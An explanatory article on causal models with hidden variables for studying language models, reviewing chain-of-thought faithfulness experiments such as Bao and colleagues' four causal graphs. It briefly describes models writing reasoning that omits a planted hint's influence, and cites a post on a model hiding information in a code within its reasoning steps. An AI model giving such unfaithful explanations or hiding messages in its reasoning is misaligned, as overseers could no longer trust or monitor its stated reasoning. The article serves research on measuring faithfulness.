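# Causal models with latent variables for analysing the behaviour of language models

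## Causal graphs, hidden variables and when an effect can be identified

A causal model describes mathematically which quantities in a system determine which others, and what would happen to the rest if someone changed one of them from outside. Epidemiologists and economists have long used causal models to judge whether a drug or a tax has an effect, often from records of people who chose their own treatment. More recently, researchers have applied them to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

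When a language model writes out its reasoning, or chain of thought, before answering, does the answer depend on that reasoning, or would the model have given it anyway? Does a phrase in the instruction improve answers, or do people merely use it on different questions? If a model plays the part of a survey respondent, can we learn anything about how people react to a message from its reaction? The data usually lack some of the information needed to answer these questions, such as how hard the user's question was, what the model had computed before its first visible word, and which documents were in its training data. Statisticians call a variable latent, or hidden, when it belongs in the causal model but is not in the data.

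### Variables, arrows and noise

The standard formalism owes most to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and Beretta (2026), in *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, gives a recent account of it. Its central object is the structural causal model, or SCM: a set of variables with one rule for each, a function that computes the variable from its direct causes and an independent noise term. The noise term stands for everything else that affects the variable. For an instruction I, a chain of thought C and an answer Y, an SCM might read

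I := U_I,  C := f(I, U_C),  Y := g(I, C, U_Y)

where the U's are the noise terms. The sign := is an assignment from right to left, as in a programming language. Changing C can change Y, while changing Y does nothing to C, and an ordinary equation could not express that difference.

An SCM can be drawn as a directed acyclic graph, or DAG, which has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect and no loops. The graph usually leaves out the noise terms. The three rules above give the arrows I → C, I → Y and C → Y. In *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) take this fully connected graph as the default for a language model, because every token can depend on all the tokens to its left. On a particular task, some of the arrows may carry no influence.

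In the simpler graph

I → C → Y

the chain of thought is a mediator, a variable through which a cause acts on an effect. If the instruction matters only because it changes the reasoning, then among cases with identical reasoning it makes no difference to the answer. An analyst who "controls for" the reasoning here has deleted the very effect she set out to measure.

Turn one arrow round and the advice reverses. In

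C ← H → Y

A confounder is a common cause of two variables that makes them correlated even if neither affects the other. For example, the difficulty of a question (H) is a confounder of the length of a model's reasoning (C) and the correctness of its answer. Models reason for longer and make more mistakes on hard questions, so long reasoning is correlated with wrong answers even if length itself does no harm. Comparing only questions of equal difficulty removes this correlation, but requires a record of each question's difficulty.

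A collider is a variable with two arrows pointing into it, and it behaves in the opposite way: the two causes start out unrelated, and holding their common effect fixed makes them correlated. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, describe one that evaluators can create by accident. Their graph contains

R → K ← S

where R is whether the model relies on its written reasoning, S is whether it has some shortcut to the answer, and K is whether the answer is correct. Among questions of equal difficulty R and S may have nothing to do with each other. Now keep only the correct answers, as some published evaluations do. A correct answer that did not come from the reasoning probably came from the shortcut, so within the retained sample a missing R predicts a present S. Nothing about the model has changed; the analyst produced the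 correlation by discarding rows.

Pan and Pan also measured the effect of such filtering. They edited a step in the model's reasoning on arithmetic problems and recorded whether the answer changed as the edit required (A). Scoring only the questions the model had originally answered correctly (K = 1) gives E[AK] / E[K], scoring all of them gives E[A], and the difference is exactly Cov(A, K) / P(K = 1). For GLM-5.3, on 1,000 problems, the filtered score was 7.4 percentage points higher, and the gap was positive in all four models they tried. The collider probably did not cause the gap, since their detector found no use of shortcuts in these runs. Differences in difficulty, measured by the number of editable operations per problem, account for 42.8 percent of the GLM-5.3 gap, and the source of the rest is unknown. Filtering on correctness can therefore introduce bias through either the collider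 or problem difficulty, and an evaluator cannot tell which from the size of the bias.

The last piece of notation is the intervention, do(X = x), which means setting a variable from outside. In the SCM it replaces the rule for X with the constant x and leaves every other rule alone. In the graph it cuts all the arrows into X, so that

D → X → Y, D → Y  becomes  X → Y ← D.

Observing X = x differs from imposing it. If a user chose X = x, the choice is evidence about whatever led to it, whereas an imposed value is not. The average treatment effect (ATE) is the difference in mean outcome between two imposed settings, E[Y | do(X = 1)] − E[Y | do(X = 0)].

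### Identification, and a phrase that seems to do harm

Suppose users of a chatbot sometimes add the words "think step by step" to a question. X is 1 if they do and 0 if they don't, D is the difficulty of the question, and Y is 1 if the answer is correct. The following numbers are invented.

| Questions | Share of all | How often users add the phrase | Accuracy with it | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
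| Hard | 50% | 80% | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Easy | 50% | 20% | 0.9 | 0.8 |

In both rows of the table, the phrase raises accuracy by 10 points. But 80 percent of the questions with the phrase are hard, so their overall accuracy is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58. Only 20 percent of the questions without it are hard, so their overall accuracy is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.72. Someone who looked only at the raw log would conclude that the phrase lowers accuracy by 14 points and might tell users to stop using it.

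The trouble is the path X ← D → Y, which analysts call a back-door path because it enters X through an arrow pointing into it. The back-door formula closes it:

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ_d P(Y | X = x, D = d) P(D = d)

The formula averages the accuracy at each level of difficulty, weighted by how common that level is among all questions. If every question included the phrase, accuracy would be 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70. If none did, it would be 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.60, so the effect of the phrase is +0.10. The raw comparison uses the same four accuracies but weights them by P(D = d | X = x), the mix of difficulty among the questions that users sent with or without the phrase.

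Adjusting for D works because D blocks every back-door path and the phrase does not affect it. Adjusting for a variable that the phrase does affect, such as the length of the reasoning, would not work. The data must also include questions of each difficulty both with and without the phrase. If nobody had ever added the phrase to an easy question, we would not have the 0.9 in the table and could not evaluate the formula.

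To identify an effect is to show that stated assumptions let one compute it from the available data, however large the sample. A failure of identification is worse than imprecision, as the same example shows once the difficulty column is gone. The log then contains three facts: half of all questions carry the phrase, accuracy with it is 0.58, and accuracy without it is 0.72. The world in the table produces those three numbers. So does a world in which users add the phrase at random and it really does lower accuracy by 14 points. A billion more lines of the same log could not tell the two apart. Difficulty has become a hidden variable H, and only an experiment, a further measurement or a further assumption will help. (One such assumption leads to the front-door formula, which works through a mediator that the confounder does not reach.)

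### Why a language model is an unusual subject

With human subjects an analyst never sees everything that led to a choice. With a language model she very nearly can. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, write the production of text as an SCM. At each step the network converts all the text so far into a probability for every possible next token, and a sampler picks one with the help of fresh random numbers:

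next token := s(p(all text so far), U)

Here p is the network, s is the sampler, and U is a random number drawn independently at each step. *Heads or Tails* (Simmons, 2025) sets up the same structure, with the prompt and the random numbers as the only outside inputs. The structure has no hidden common cause, so any dependence between an early token and a late one passes through the text.

It follows that forcing a chain of thought on the model and watching the model write the same one come to the same thing. Group the tokens into instruction, chain of thought and answer. The rules are again C := f(I, U_C) and Y := g(I, C, U_Y), and because U_C and U_Y collect the random numbers of different steps, they are independent of each other and of I. Force the chain of thought to be some text c. The rule for C drops out, which leaves

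P(Y = y | I = i, do(C = c)) = P(g(i, c, U_Y) = y).

Suppose one waits instead until the model happens to write c. Then

P(Y = y | I = i, C = c) = P(g(i, c, U_Y) = y | f(i, U_C) = c).

The condition on the right concerns only U_C, which carries no information about U_Y, so it makes no difference and one can strike it out. The two expressions are equal:

P(Y | I, do(C = c)) = P(Y | I, C = c).

Like difficulty in the log, the instruction is a common cause of C and Y. Here it is the only one, and anyone can read it in full. Unlike a psychologist studying people, an experimenter can therefore put edited reasoning after the prompt, let the model continue, and measure a causal effect without further adjustment.

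The equality holds for each particular c, but it does not help the researcher choose which c to test. *Thought Branches* (Macar, 2025) compared edits made from outside with resampling, in which the model rewrites the rest of its reasoning many times and the researcher selects versions with the property of interest. On decision-making tasks, the outside edits had smaller and less stable effects than resampling. Deleting a sentence can also fail because the model may write it again soon afterwards. In both cases the experimenter has correctly measured the effect of a text the model would seldom produce, and the result may be a poor guide to the effects of the texts it does produce.

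Some questions remain open even when every token is observed. Chatzi and colleagues ask what a model would have written on the same occasion, with the same random draws, if one earlier token had been different. Suppose the next token was A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, the sampler picked A, and changing the earlier token moves the probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3. Whether the sampler would still have picked A depends on how it works. Suppose it draws a number r between 0 and 1 and originally outputs A when r is below 0.6. If it outputs A after the change when r is below 0.7, it would always have picked A again. If it instead outputs A when r is above 0.3, which is contrived but gives the same probabilities, it would have picked A again only half of the time. The observed text is consistent with both rules. Chatzi and colleagues choose a sampler that adds random noise to the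 logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the largest sum. This guarantees that the original token stays the same unless another token's probability rose by a larger factor. The answer is then well defined, but it depends on a choice of sampler that the data could not have determined.

### Where hidden variables come back

The equality above requires the whole context, which hardly any study uses. An analyst reduces a prompt to a label such as "arithmetic" or "contains a hint", and a page of reasoning to "correct" or "incorrect". Bao and colleagues suggest that a model sometimes has a latent belief about the answer before it starts to write, and that the chain of thought then explains that belief without having produced it. For a single fixed instruction, the network computes this belief, H, from the instruction, so H is the same on every run and cannot make C and Y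 vary together. But when an analyst pools a thousand questions under the label "arithmetic", H varies between questions while the label stays the same. The fork C ← H → Y then returns, even though the full text of every question was available.

*CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2021) addresses an early version of this problem in programs that classify the sentiment of news articles. The classification may correlate with the mention of a particular politician, but journalists also choose different adjectives when they write about a controversial figure, and the adjectives may be what affects the classification. Every word of the article is observed, but "mentions this politician" is a coarse summary of the text, and what the summary leaves out confounds the comparison. Feder, Oved and colleagues retrained the network's internal representation to remove one concept while keeping the correlated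 ones, then measured how the classifications changed.

The written chain of thought may itself be a coarse summary. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, argues that reasoning happens mainly in the sequence of the network's internal states, but offers this more as a default working hypothesis than as a conclusion about every task. The claim is compatible with the derivation. In an ordinary model the visible text determines the internal states, so mathematically nothing is missing from the context, but a person cannot recover those states by reading the text as English. Researchers with access to the network can record the states, called activations, and so observe part of what would otherwise be hidden.

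In some systems, the text does not fully determine the computation that follows. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studies models that pass vectors of numbers, instead of words, from one reasoning step to the next. The paper treats each vector as a variable in an SCM with its own noise term. An intervention replaces one vector with another and lets the change carry through the later steps. The whole chain is a hidden variable for anyone who has only the text. *Accelerating Language Model Workflows with Prompt Choreography* (2025) describes workflows that chain several model calls and save time by storing each message's numerical encoding for reuse. That encoding may contain information from earlier messages that is missing from the message's text. A later message then depends on its more distant ancestors even when the text of its immediate parents is fixed, and removing that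 dependence requires fixing the parents' encodings.

Several providers let a model write a long stretch of thinking before its visible reasoning, and show the user only a summary of it or nothing at all. This text, T, comes after the instruction and before everything the user sees, and it can affect both the visible reasoning C and the answer Y. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the model chooses option A or option B in T with equal probability, that the visible reasoning argues for the chosen option 90 percent of the time, and that the answer always matches the choice in T. An outsider will find that the answer agrees with the visible reasoning 90 percent of the time. But if she could force the visible reasoning to argue for A, the answer would be A only half the time, the same as if she had forced it to argue for B. The provider has T on file and could adjust for it, but the outsider can't,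 like the analyst whose data had no difficulty column.

Training data are also unobserved, and they matter most when someone compares a model's output with a known result. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026) uses language models to simulate the participants of published survey experiments. One had 4,003 American respondents, some of whom learned that 79 percent of Americans think people in the country should try to fight global warming. Anthropic's Sonnet model recognised that experiment in all 20 calls. The published finding may therefore have influenced the simulated one, although recognising a study doesn't establish that the model recalled its result. If it did have an influence, the two findings would agree because they share a source, and their agreement would be poor evidence that the model can predict an experiment nobody has run.

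The log in the earlier example did not include the difficulty of the question, and a real log also leaves out the user's expertise, patience and reasons for asking. Simulated users have a similar gap. In *The Illusion of Intervention*, Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) note that a short description such as "a 30-year-old man" leaves most of a person unspecified, and that a model fills in the rest from everything in its context, including the treatment. Two simulated users with the same description but different treatments can therefore end up as different people. Lin and colleagues check for this with negative controls, which are questions about traits that the treatment could not change in a real person.

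### Three systems that one graph might describe

Every effect occurs within some system, and a study of a language model can concern at least three: the model's own output, the world that its training text describes, and the people who use it or whose reactions it imitates. A variable called "answer" or "response" can belong to any of them, so it is easy to switch between systems without noticing.

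The effect of the context on the model's own output is as easy to identify as any effect in causal inference, because anyone who controls the full context can change it and run the model again.

The world that produced the training text, by contrast, contains causes that the text may not record. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records of the expert's choices and their outcomes, but not of what the expert knew, correctly learns that in those records the opened box always contains the prize: P(prize | box 1 opened) = 1. The prize's location is a common cause of the expert's choice and the outcome, so when the model chooses a box itself without knowing the location, the back-door formula gives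 P(prize | do(open box 1)) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½. A model that conditions on its own choice as if the expert had made it will assign the prize a probability of 1 instead of ½.

If the location is visible in the context, conditioning and intervening agree again, much as they do for tokens. But Ortega and colleagues add that the right answer depends on the direction of the causal arrows. If opening a box had determined where the prize was, the probability of 1 would have been correct for interventions too. The model's probabilities don't show which direction is right. *Deep Autoregressive Models as Causal Inference Engines* (2024) builds on the same point. One network trained on sequences of observations can supply all the conditional probabilities that a causal calculation needs, but the formula that combines them has to come from a causal diagram the researcher already has.

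The effect of a message on a language model's simulated answers is trivially identified, since one can run the simulation with and without the message, but its effect on people requires a separate comparison with people. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, had three language models predict the answers of 59,508 participants in 62 countries to a climate survey, under 11 different interventions. The models' predictions of individual answers were off by an average of 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, against 23 to 24 for simple regressions fitted to human data. Their estimates of how much each intervention moved people were off by about 9 points, against a little over 4 for the regressions. Across countries, the two kinds of error were only weakly correlated (a rank correlation of 0.10). All three were small models from earlier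 generations, and a current one might well do better on both measures, but the need for a separate comparison should remain.

Simmons formalises this separation. A simulation has a simulator (the language model), a referent (the thing simulated) and an observer, who translates the model's tokens into states of the referent. The simulation succeeds for that observer if the translated output has the distribution implied by the observer's own causal model of the referent. For example, a model that gives "Heads" a probability of 0.51 and "Tails" 0.49 is close to a fair coin under ordinary sampling, but it produces heads every time if the sampler always takes the likelier token. We know the causal structure of the model's output completely in both cases, but only the first simulates a coin. Simmons acknowledges that the definition is limited to testing the model against the observer's idea of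 the referent, because nobody has direct access to the referent's true structure. The observer's idea of a coin is good, but their idea of a voter in Morocco may not be.

### Two words with two meanings each

Most writing on chain of thought treats faithfulness as a property of explanations. An explanation is faithful to the extent that the reasons it states match what influenced the answer. For example, a user might write "I think the answer is B", and the model might answer B because of that remark. If its reasoning mentions only the merits of B, the explanation is unfaithful.

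In causal inference the word names an assumption about data. The causal faithfulness assumption holds that every independence in the data comes from the graph and not from effects that happen to cancel. Beretta gives the classic counterexample, here with the letters for instruction, reasoning and answer standing for numerical quantities:

I := U_I,  C := αI + U_C,  Y := I + βC + U_Y

The instruction I affects the answer Y directly with strength 1 and through the reasoning C with strength αβ. Substituting for C gives Y = (1 + αβ)I + βU_C + U_Y. If α is 2 and β is −0.5, the coefficient on I is zero, so instruction and answer are independent in the data although two paths connect them. Something similar could happen if a worked example in a prompt helped the answer by improving the reasoning but directly harmed it by the same amount. An experimenter who varied only the prompt would find no effect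 on the answer at any sample size. If she also held the reasoning fixed, she would find the direct effect of 1. A program that infers graphs from independences would miss the arrow from instruction to answer and could also conclude that the answer causes the reasoning, because the graph I → C ← Y fits the same pattern.

Many researchers dismiss exact cancellation because it requires a coincidence of parameters, but near-cancellation requires much less of one. Beretta cites 2013 work by Uhler and colleagues which found that violations of faithfulness, the assumption that such cancellation does not occur, are a more serious problem than the usual argument suggests when samples are finite and statistical tests allow for error. Anyone who reads "no significant effect" as "no arrow" is relying on this assumption. The honesty of the model's explanations does not affect whether it holds.

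"Consistency" also has two meanings. Answer consistency means that the final answer follows from the reasoning written before it. Bao and colleagues count a consistency error when correct steps precede a wrong answer or wrong steps precede a correct one. Answer consistency also differs from explanation faithfulness. If the model that took the user's hint wrote an argument leading to B, its answer is consistent but its explanation is still unfaithful.

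The consistency assumption belongs to causal inference, and it links what one observes to what one would get by intervening. Write Y(1) for the outcome a case would have under treatment and Y(0) for its outcome without. Lin and colleagues state the assumption, in their own letters, as

Y = X·Y(1) + (1 − X)·Y(0)

so that the outcome seen under a treatment is the outcome that imposing the treatment would have produced. It can fail when one label covers several treatments. Perhaps some users type "think step by step" before the question and others after it, the position matters, and an engineer plans to append it automatically to every prompt. The log then records a mixture of two treatments and the engineer will deliver only one of them.

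Experiments on chains of thought can go wrong in the same way. The assumption holds if the forced reasoning is placed exactly where the model's own reasoning would have been, because the network then receives identical tokens. Some interfaces do not allow this, so the experimenter has to paste the reasoning into the user's message. This changes the context even though the words are the same, so the model's answers are responses to a different treatment.

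## Four causal graphs for an instruction, a chain of thought and an answer

Starting from the fully connected graph, Bao and colleagues set out to find whether the chain of thought C, the instruction I, both or neither directly influence the answer Y on a given task. Their study came out in 2024 and appeared at COLING, a computational linguistics conference, in 2025.

The instruction, I, is the wording of the whole prompt. For a model that has to add 625126 and 542611, the prompt contains a request to act as a maths teacher, a template for the steps and the sum itself. The underlying question, the task and the model stay constant within each experiment, so an arrow I → Y means that rewording the prompt changes the answer even when the written steps stay the same. The arrow doesn't represent the answer's dependence on the numbers being added.

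### Four graphs and the behaviour each implies

| Graph | Arrows | Implied behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | I → C → Y | Reasoning: the model gets its answer from the steps |
| Common cause | C ← I → Y | Explaining: the steps accompany an answer that does not depend on them |
| Full connection | I → C → Y, I → Y | A mixture of reasoning and explaining |
| Isolation | No arrow into Y | Recall of the answer from the question alone, or guesswork |

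The graphs differ only in their arrows into Y. Bao and colleagues test whether C affects Y, and whether I affects Y by any route that does not pass through C. They do not test whether I affects C. *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) describes the same three variables in terms of mediation. The direct effect is the effect on the answer of changing the input while the reasoning stays fixed, and the indirect effect is the effect that passes through the reasoning.

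Bao and colleagues treat the chain as the ideal. In a model with this graph, improving the steps can improve the answers, whereas under the common-cause graph, changing the steps would not affect the answer. Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, compare isolation to memorising the answer, but a model that answers more or less at random would have the same graph.

### The belief missing from the graphs

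The latent belief with which Bao and colleagues explain the common-cause graph appears only in their prose, and in the graph the instruction does all the work. Drawing the belief in as H, and adding Q for the question, gives

Q → H ← I,  H → C,  H → Y

with C → Y as well if the steps make a difference. H varies across the hundreds of questions in each experiment, and so does its firmness.

A test of the instruction can therefore miss H's effect on the answer. Suppose the model recognises an easy question and is certain of the answer. Rewording the request does not change H, so it does not change Y either. If corrupting the steps also makes no difference, an experimenter will conclude that nothing points into Y and draw the isolation graph, although H is producing both the reasoning and the answer. On a question where the model is less certain, the mechanism is the same, but the new wording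 shifts H, the answer changes, and the experimenter draws the common-cause graph. A chain can mislead in a similar way, because H → Y goes undetected if none of the rewordings changes H.

Tests of the reasoning are more reliable, because setting C to a particular text removes the arrow from H to C, so any resulting change in the answer must have come through C → Y.

Adding H also makes the graphs a weaker guide to whether an explanation is faithful. Bao and colleagues expect that explanations may be unfaithful wherever the instruction has its own arrow into the answer. *the case for cot unfaithfulness is overstated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that a model might work out the answer internally and then write an accurate transcript of how it did so. The graph would then be C ← H → Y, and the steps would correctly explain the answer without affecting it. The post also describes the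 opposite failure, in which a model passes itself information through a code hidden in the wording of the steps. The effect C → Y would then be strong, but the argument a person could read in the steps would be irrelevant to how the model reached the answer.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for such a belief in five small models. They recorded each model's internal activations at the last token before the reasoning began and used them to predict its eventual yes-or-no answer. They measured success by AUC, the probability that the predictor ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, where 0.5 is chance. AUC was between 0.81 and 1.00 on three tasks, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on the fourth, logical deduction. Without written reasoning, the models were on average less accurate on that task than on the others, and four of the five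 improved once they could reason, so part of the answer was probably still undecided when they began to write.

Cox and colleagues then pushed the activations towards the opposite answer while the model wrote. The answer often flipped, and the text changed in two ways. Sometimes the model invented a premise to support the new answer, for example that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which is what an arrow H → C would produce. Sometimes it stated true premises and gave an answer that did not follow from them, which requires a route from H to Y that avoids C. Because they pushed the activations at every token after the prompt, including the answer's, we can't tell from the experiment how much of a belief's ordinary influence takes each route.

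The strength of the model's prior belief may also confound the relationship between unchanged answers and unfaithful reasoning, which researchers sometimes treat as interchangeable. They often call reasoning post-hoc, and suspect it of being unfaithful, when the model gives the same answer with and without it. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that unchanged answers occurred mostly where the prior belief was strong, while unfaithful explanations occurred more often where it was weak.

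### Testing the two arrows

To test C → Y, Bao and colleagues kept the instruction fixed and replaced the model's own steps. They used either correct steps, which they had for four of their six tasks, or a corrupted version of the model's steps. To corrupt the steps, they replaced the numbers with random ones in mathematical problems and negated the last third of the statements in logical problems.

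To test I → Y, they kept the steps fixed and changed the instruction. Either GPT-4 rewrote it to have the model solve a maths problem as someone in a different profession would, such as a detective, a judge, an artist or a chef following a recipe, or they added a hint of the form "I think the correct answer is w", where w was wrong. For arithmetic, w was the true answer with one digit changed. They ran both versions with the model's own steps and, where available, with the correct ones.

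Let Y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average treatment effect of the corrupted steps is then a difference in accuracy,

ATE = E[Y | I, do(C = corrupted)] − E[Y | I, C = the model's own steps],

and the effect of a planted hint is

ATE = E[Y | C, do(I = with hint)] − E[Y | C, I = original].

Because every question appears in both conditions, Bao and colleagues could use McNemar's test, which looks only at questions whose score changed. If m of them went from right to wrong and n from wrong to right, out of N in all, the ATE is (n − m)/N and the test statistic is

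(m − n)² / (m + n).

If the treatment made no difference, a score that changed would be as likely to rise as to fall, and the statistic would exceed 6.63 only about 1% of the time. Bao and colleagues drew an arrow when the statistic exceeded 6.63 in at least one of the relevant tests.

The test can find a smaller effect significant and a larger one not. A planted hint lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on one set of 600 logic problems by 1.7 points, a net loss of 10 questions, and the result was significant. Rewording the instruction lowered GPT-4's accuracy on 500 multiplications by 4.4 points, a net loss of 22, but the result was not significant. Given these results, the hint can have changed no more than about 14 scores, nearly all for the worse, while the rewording must have changed about 70 or more, in both directions. Concluding "no arrow" from the second result therefore depends on the test's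 statistical power as well as on the model's behaviour.

Bao and colleagues adapted these manipulations from two 2023 papers. The corrupted steps come from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Lanham and colleagues had one model write a mistaken version of a single sentence of the reasoning, then let the model under test write the rest of the reasoning and answer. They also cut the reasoning short, which changed the answer more than 60 percent of the time on a set of algebra problems and less than 10 percent of the time on three sets of science questions. Larger models generally depended less on their reasoning, and any given model depended less on it for easier sums. Lanham and colleagues also reworded the reasoning to check whether its exact phrasing carried hidden information, and Bao and colleagues applied that idea to the instruction.

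The planted hint goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by Turpin and colleagues (2023). As Lanham and colleagues describe it, worked examples in the prompt biased the model towards an answer, and the model wrote reasoning that supported this answer without referring to the bias. Turpin's models wrote fresh reasoning under the bias, which could therefore reach the answer through C or around it. Bao and colleagues froze the reasoning, which leaves only the route around it. (Whether a model mentions such a hint is a separate question, with its own experiments.)

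Bao and colleagues tried several corruptions before settling on these. Negating statements at the beginning or in the middle of a logical argument had little effect, and shuffling the steps or swapping names typically made the model restart its reasoning. They kept the kind that preserved the model's dependence on the text. Choosing corruptions this way is reasonable for finding out whether C can affect Y at all, but poor for estimating how much C usually affects Y.

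GPT-3.5 scored 0.674 on addition when it wrote its steps and answer together, and 0.782 when the experimenters supplied those steps and asked only for the answer. They sampled at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely token, so identical contexts should have given nearly identical results. The contexts probably differed. The comparisons between treatments are still fair because they all use 0.782 as the baseline, but they measure how the model answers when it is given the steps.

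### Word problems and long addition

The study tested four models on six tasks, giving 24 model-task pairs. The mathematical tasks, with 500 questions each, were six-digit addition, three-digit multiplication and GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. The logical tasks were ProofWriter (600 questions) and FOLIO (204), which ask whether a conclusion follows from stated premises, and LogiQA (600), which draws on exam questions in verbal reasoning.

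| | Addition | Multiplication | GSM8K | ProofWriter | FOLIO | LogiQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Common cause | Isolation | Full | Full | Common cause | Common cause |
| Llama 2 70B | Full | Full | Full | Full | Isolation | Isolation |
| GPT-3.5 | Common cause | Full | Chain | Full | Chain | Full |
| GPT-4 | Common cause | Chain | Chain | Full | Isolation | Isolation |

The totals are 4 chains, 5 common causes, 10 full connections and 5 isolations. All four models date from 2023 and are several generations out of date, so these counts are little evidence about current systems. Fu and colleagues have since repeated the analysis on models trained to reason at length. Even in 2023, greater accuracy did not reliably come with a better graph. GPT-4 was much more accurate than GPT-3.5, but each had two chains.

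Some of the labels are less informative than they look. Llama 2 7B got only 0.2 percent of its multiplications right, so corrupting the steps could have changed every wrong answer to a different wrong answer while barely affecting accuracy. Its "isolation" label therefore reflects its inability to multiply. GPT-4's "chain" label on GSM8K depends entirely on the test with correct steps, which raised accuracy by 5.2 points. Corrupted steps lowered it by 1.6 points, which was not statistically significant. When Fu and colleagues left out the correct-steps test, the label for GPT-4 on GSM8K changed to "isolation".

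GPT-3.5 gives the sharpest contrast. Each cell below is its accuracy.

| What the model received | GSM8K | Addition | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own steps | 0.742 | 0.782 | 0.454 |
| Correct steps | 1.000 | 0.768 | 0.638 |
| Corrupted steps | 0.018 | 0.764 | 0.000 |
| Its own steps, reworded instruction | 0.742 | 0.532 | 0.488 |
| Its own steps, planted wrong answer | 0.746 | 0.228 | 0.412 |

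On the word problems, the answer followed the steps, and neither a chef's vocabulary nor a wrong suggestion made any difference. On addition, correct and corrupted steps gave practically the same accuracy, while a wrong suggestion lowered it by 55 points. This fits the results Bao and colleagues got when they asked GPT-3.5 for the answer alone. It got 96 percent of the additions right but only 30 percent of the word problems. Steps were hardly necessary for addition, and asking for them lowered its accuracy.

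Bao and colleagues take the effect of the hint as evidence that the hint changed the model's belief. But the model might have copied w from the prompt when answering, without having believed anything, and accuracy alone cannot distinguish these two explanations.

The GSM8K column also has a less flattering explanation. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, points out that solutions in this dataset usually end by stating the answer, so an experimenter who corrupts the steps may only be corrupting the answer that the model then copies. In Qwen 2.5-3B, a small open model, corrupting the last third of the solution lowered accuracy by 76 points, but by only 4 when the sentence stating the answer had been removed first. Garcia also gave models correct reasoning that ended in a wrong answer. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters usually followed the wrong answer, one with 14 billion did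 so 30 percent of the time, and one with 32 billion did so about 1 percent of the time.

The score of 1.000 with correct steps looks much like copying, and the fall to 0.018 may also reflect copying. The steps for addition work through the sum digit by digit but leave the model to put the total together, so part of the difference between the two tasks may come from their format.

Multiplication is better evidence that reasoning can affect the answer. The steps list partial products, such as 3432, 17160 and 514800, which the model still has to add up, so it can't copy the final answer from them. Corrupting the steps lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy from 0.454 to 0.000 and GPT-4's from 0.858 to 0.040. Both models must therefore have been using the partial products.

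### Whether the graph predicts inconsistent answers

An answer should agree with the reasoning steps if it comes from them, but it may not if both come from the instruction. Bao and colleagues therefore expected answers to be inconsistent with the steps least often in chain graphs and most often in common-cause graphs. The extreme cases match this expectation. On addition, where both GPT models had the common-cause graph, 64.8 percent of GPT-3.5's responses and 74.4 percent of GPT-4's were inconsistent, while on GSM8K, where both had the chain graph, none were.

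When GPT-4 did addition, 74.6% of its responses contained faulty steps. Nearly all of these, 74.4% of all responses, still ended in the correct sum, so the steps as written did not produce those answers.

The pattern does not hold between the extremes. GPT-4's graph for multiplication is a chain, but its error rate on that task is 17.8 percent, about three times its 6.0 percent on ProofWriter, where its graph is fully connected. GPT-3.5 has an error rate of 12.5 percent on both FOLIO, where its graph is a chain, and LogiQA, where its graph is fully connected. Bao and colleagues also leave isolations out of their comparison of graph types and error rates. GPT-4's graph for LogiQA is an isolation, and its error rate there was 1.0 percent, lower than on one of the two tasks where its graph is a chain.

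An arrow from C to Y means only that changing the steps changes the answer, not that the model draws the right conclusion from them. Nearly all of GPT-4's inconsistent multiplications had correct steps and a wrong answer. In one, the answer depended on the three partial products above, but the model made a mistake when adding them and got 533392 instead of 535392.

The scoring also makes multiplication look worse than the other tasks. For arithmetic, Bao and colleagues compared the written equations with a standard solution. For GSM8K and the logical tasks, two of them read 200 responses per task and counted reasoning as incorrect if, among other things, it failed to reach the right answer. Under that rule, correct reasoning can hardly ever precede a wrong answer, and the recorded rate of this combination was zero almost everywhere. If only wrong steps before a right answer are counted, GPT-4's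 error rates return to the predicted order, with 0 and 1.2 percent for the chains, 6.0 percent for the full connection and 74.4 percent for the common cause. GPT-3.5's rates still don't follow that order. Its rate is 0.4 percent on multiplication, where its graph is fully connected, and 12.5 percent on FOLIO, where its graph is a chain.

The hidden belief H helps to explain why consistency between the steps C and the answer Y is weak evidence that C causes Y. If H produces both, and C describes H accurately, then C and Y will agree perfectly with no arrow between them. They disagree only when C describes H poorly. GPT-4 could add six-digit numbers well but described the procedure badly, so the mismatch was easy to see. A model that explained its beliefs more fluently would have the same graph but give few inconsistent answers.

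### When the model repairs the damage

The tests of C → Y can misclassify a model that detects the errors in the corrupted steps, works the problem out again and answers correctly. Accuracy doesn't fall, so the experimenter records that the model ignored its reasoning, when it may have processed that reasoning more carefully than a model misled by the errors.

*the case for cot unfaithfulness is overstated* illustrates this with a person whose voice an experimenter can control. When the person is asked which language people in Paris speak, the experimenter makes them say that everyone in France speaks Italian, then gives them back their voice for the last word. They can answer "French", which is true but contradicts what they have just said, or "Italian", which is consistent but false. A truthful person would say "French", and would fail a test of whether their answers follow from their reasoning.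 Cox and colleagues likewise allow that the correct answer is perhaps the one we should want here.

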